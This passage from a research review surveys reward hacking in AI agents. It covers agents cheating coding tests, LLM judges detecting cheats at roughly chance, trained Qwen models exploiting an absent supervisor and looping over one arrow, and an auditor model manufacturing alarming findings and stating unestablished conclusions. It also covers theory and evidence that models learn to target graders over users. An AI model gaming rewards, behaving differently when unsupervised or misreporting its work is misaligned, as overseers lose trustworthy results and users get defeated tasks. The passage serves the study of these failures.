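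The task text and the record of earlier work are both part of the specification, so a designer who includes the record to help agents build on one another's work may also teach them how to cheat. Rejecting the cheat doesn't remove this risk, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

### Whether another model can catch the cheating

If a test suite has gaps, a developer could have a second model read each attempt and withhold the reward when it finds cheating. Deshpande and colleagues tested this with 517 of their transcripts, 249 of which contained no cheating. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

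The reported "detection rate" is the average of two F1 scores, one for cheating transcripts and one for clean ones, not the share of cheats found. Each F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of cases it found. Guessing at random would score about 50% on an evenly mixed set, so GPT-5.2 did no better than chance when it saw only one transcript. The models had the most trouble with cheats that depended on the meaning of the task, such as a solution that technically works but defeats the task's purpose.

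The transcripts may be unusually difficult because Deshpande and colleagues asked for cheats that were hard to spot. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Comparing attempts would fit easily into GRPO, which already produces several attempts at each task. But if most of the attempts contain the same cheat, the detector has fewer clean examples to compare them with, and Deshpande and colleagues found that clean examples help.

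In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can tell whether an agent has used one, without relying on a judge. Counts of planted loopholes used are therefore reliable, but an agent could still find a loophole that nobody planted. Efroni also tests whether warnings in the prompt prevent cheating, including kinds that the warnings don't describe.

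### Language models in grids with a hidden reward

None of these tests shows how training on a faulty reward changes a model. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using small grid tasks written as text. Each task has an observed reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. They used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

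In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square, and the agent loses points for taking it if a supervisor is present, but not otherwise. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The table gives approximate scores on separate test episodes after training.

| Task | Model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
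|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion, two of three runs | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion, training not finished | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

Before training, all four models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between the two rewards. The gap therefore came from training, which tests of finished models can't establish on their own. But training failed on the two tasks for different reasons. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns the most observed reward when the supervisor is away, so the specification is wrong. In Boat Race, the agent moved back and forth over one arrow, although Çağatan and Zhao consider complete laps the best policy overall. The agent never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce one.

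A third task had the same flaw as the one with the robot that falls at once. The agent had to reach a goal on an island and lost a point per step, and the episode ended when it reached either the goal or the water. Smaller models learned to walk into the water because they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal instead.

Çağatan and Zhao tried common remedies for poor exploration, but these didn't solve the problem. They rewarded more varied word choices, gave the agent a longer memory and told it to question the obvious move. The last change delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. The models were small and the worlds very simple, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about commercial training. Pan and colleagues had found that greater capability can make a wrong proxy more harmful, but these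 results show no simple trend with model size.

Çağatan and Zhao also tested larger models without training them. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the observed reward for watering tomatoes and 3.41 on the hidden one. However, the prompt never stated the goal, so a low hidden score may mean that the model misunderstood the task. When they told one Qwen3 model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still less than half the maximum. A misunderstanding can also raise a score. Another Qwen3 model got a high safety score for not avoiding an off switch, but only because it mistook the switch for something to collect.

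### What laboratories disclose

Laboratories sometimes report how their own rewards failed. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes training a language model to investigate other models for bad behaviour. The first reward scored how concerning the model's findings were, and the model learned to manufacture alarming ones. Rosu and Wang then planted a hidden behaviour in each target and gave a yes-or-no reward, but the model learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

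Rosu and Wang replaced both with a judge that compares two investigations of the same target. They also made half of the targets harmless, which kept false alarms low. The trained model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. Robot designers describe the same trial and error. Because Rosu and Wang had planted the behaviours, they could check the findings against a known answer, which most designers can't do.

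Laboratories choose which cases to publish, so their accounts can't show how often rewards fail. They leave out failures that nobody noticed and those that a company prefers to keep private. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and a language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and a rate can't be calculated from them without the number of tasks that agents completed normally. Users also can't see which training environment, if any, produced the behaviour.

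### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

Mass-produced environments could also change which general strategies a model learns. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will accept and aims for that, even if the user wants something else.

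For example, suppose a model makes a million attempts, split evenly across its environments. With ten environments, it gets 100,000 attempts to practise a trick that works in only one of them. With 10,000 environments, it gets only 100 attempts to practise each such trick, but it can still practise predicting the grader in all million. Similarly, in an earlier toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates.

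Honest problem-solving also works across environments when graders are accurate, so variety alone doesn't determine which strategy a model learns. If the graders in many environments accept wrong work, predicting the grader gets more reward than doing the task, and adding more environments of the same quality could strengthen that habit. If the graders are nearly always right, the two strategies get about the same reward, and the result may depend on which is easier to learn.

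Evidence from real training runs is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and found that versions from later in training more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, which found no such effect. The two models differ in size, data and training, so the experiments don't show whether the variety of environments caused the different results. A direct test of the prediction would train copies of one model on more and less varied environments, with the same amount of compute and equally accurate graders.
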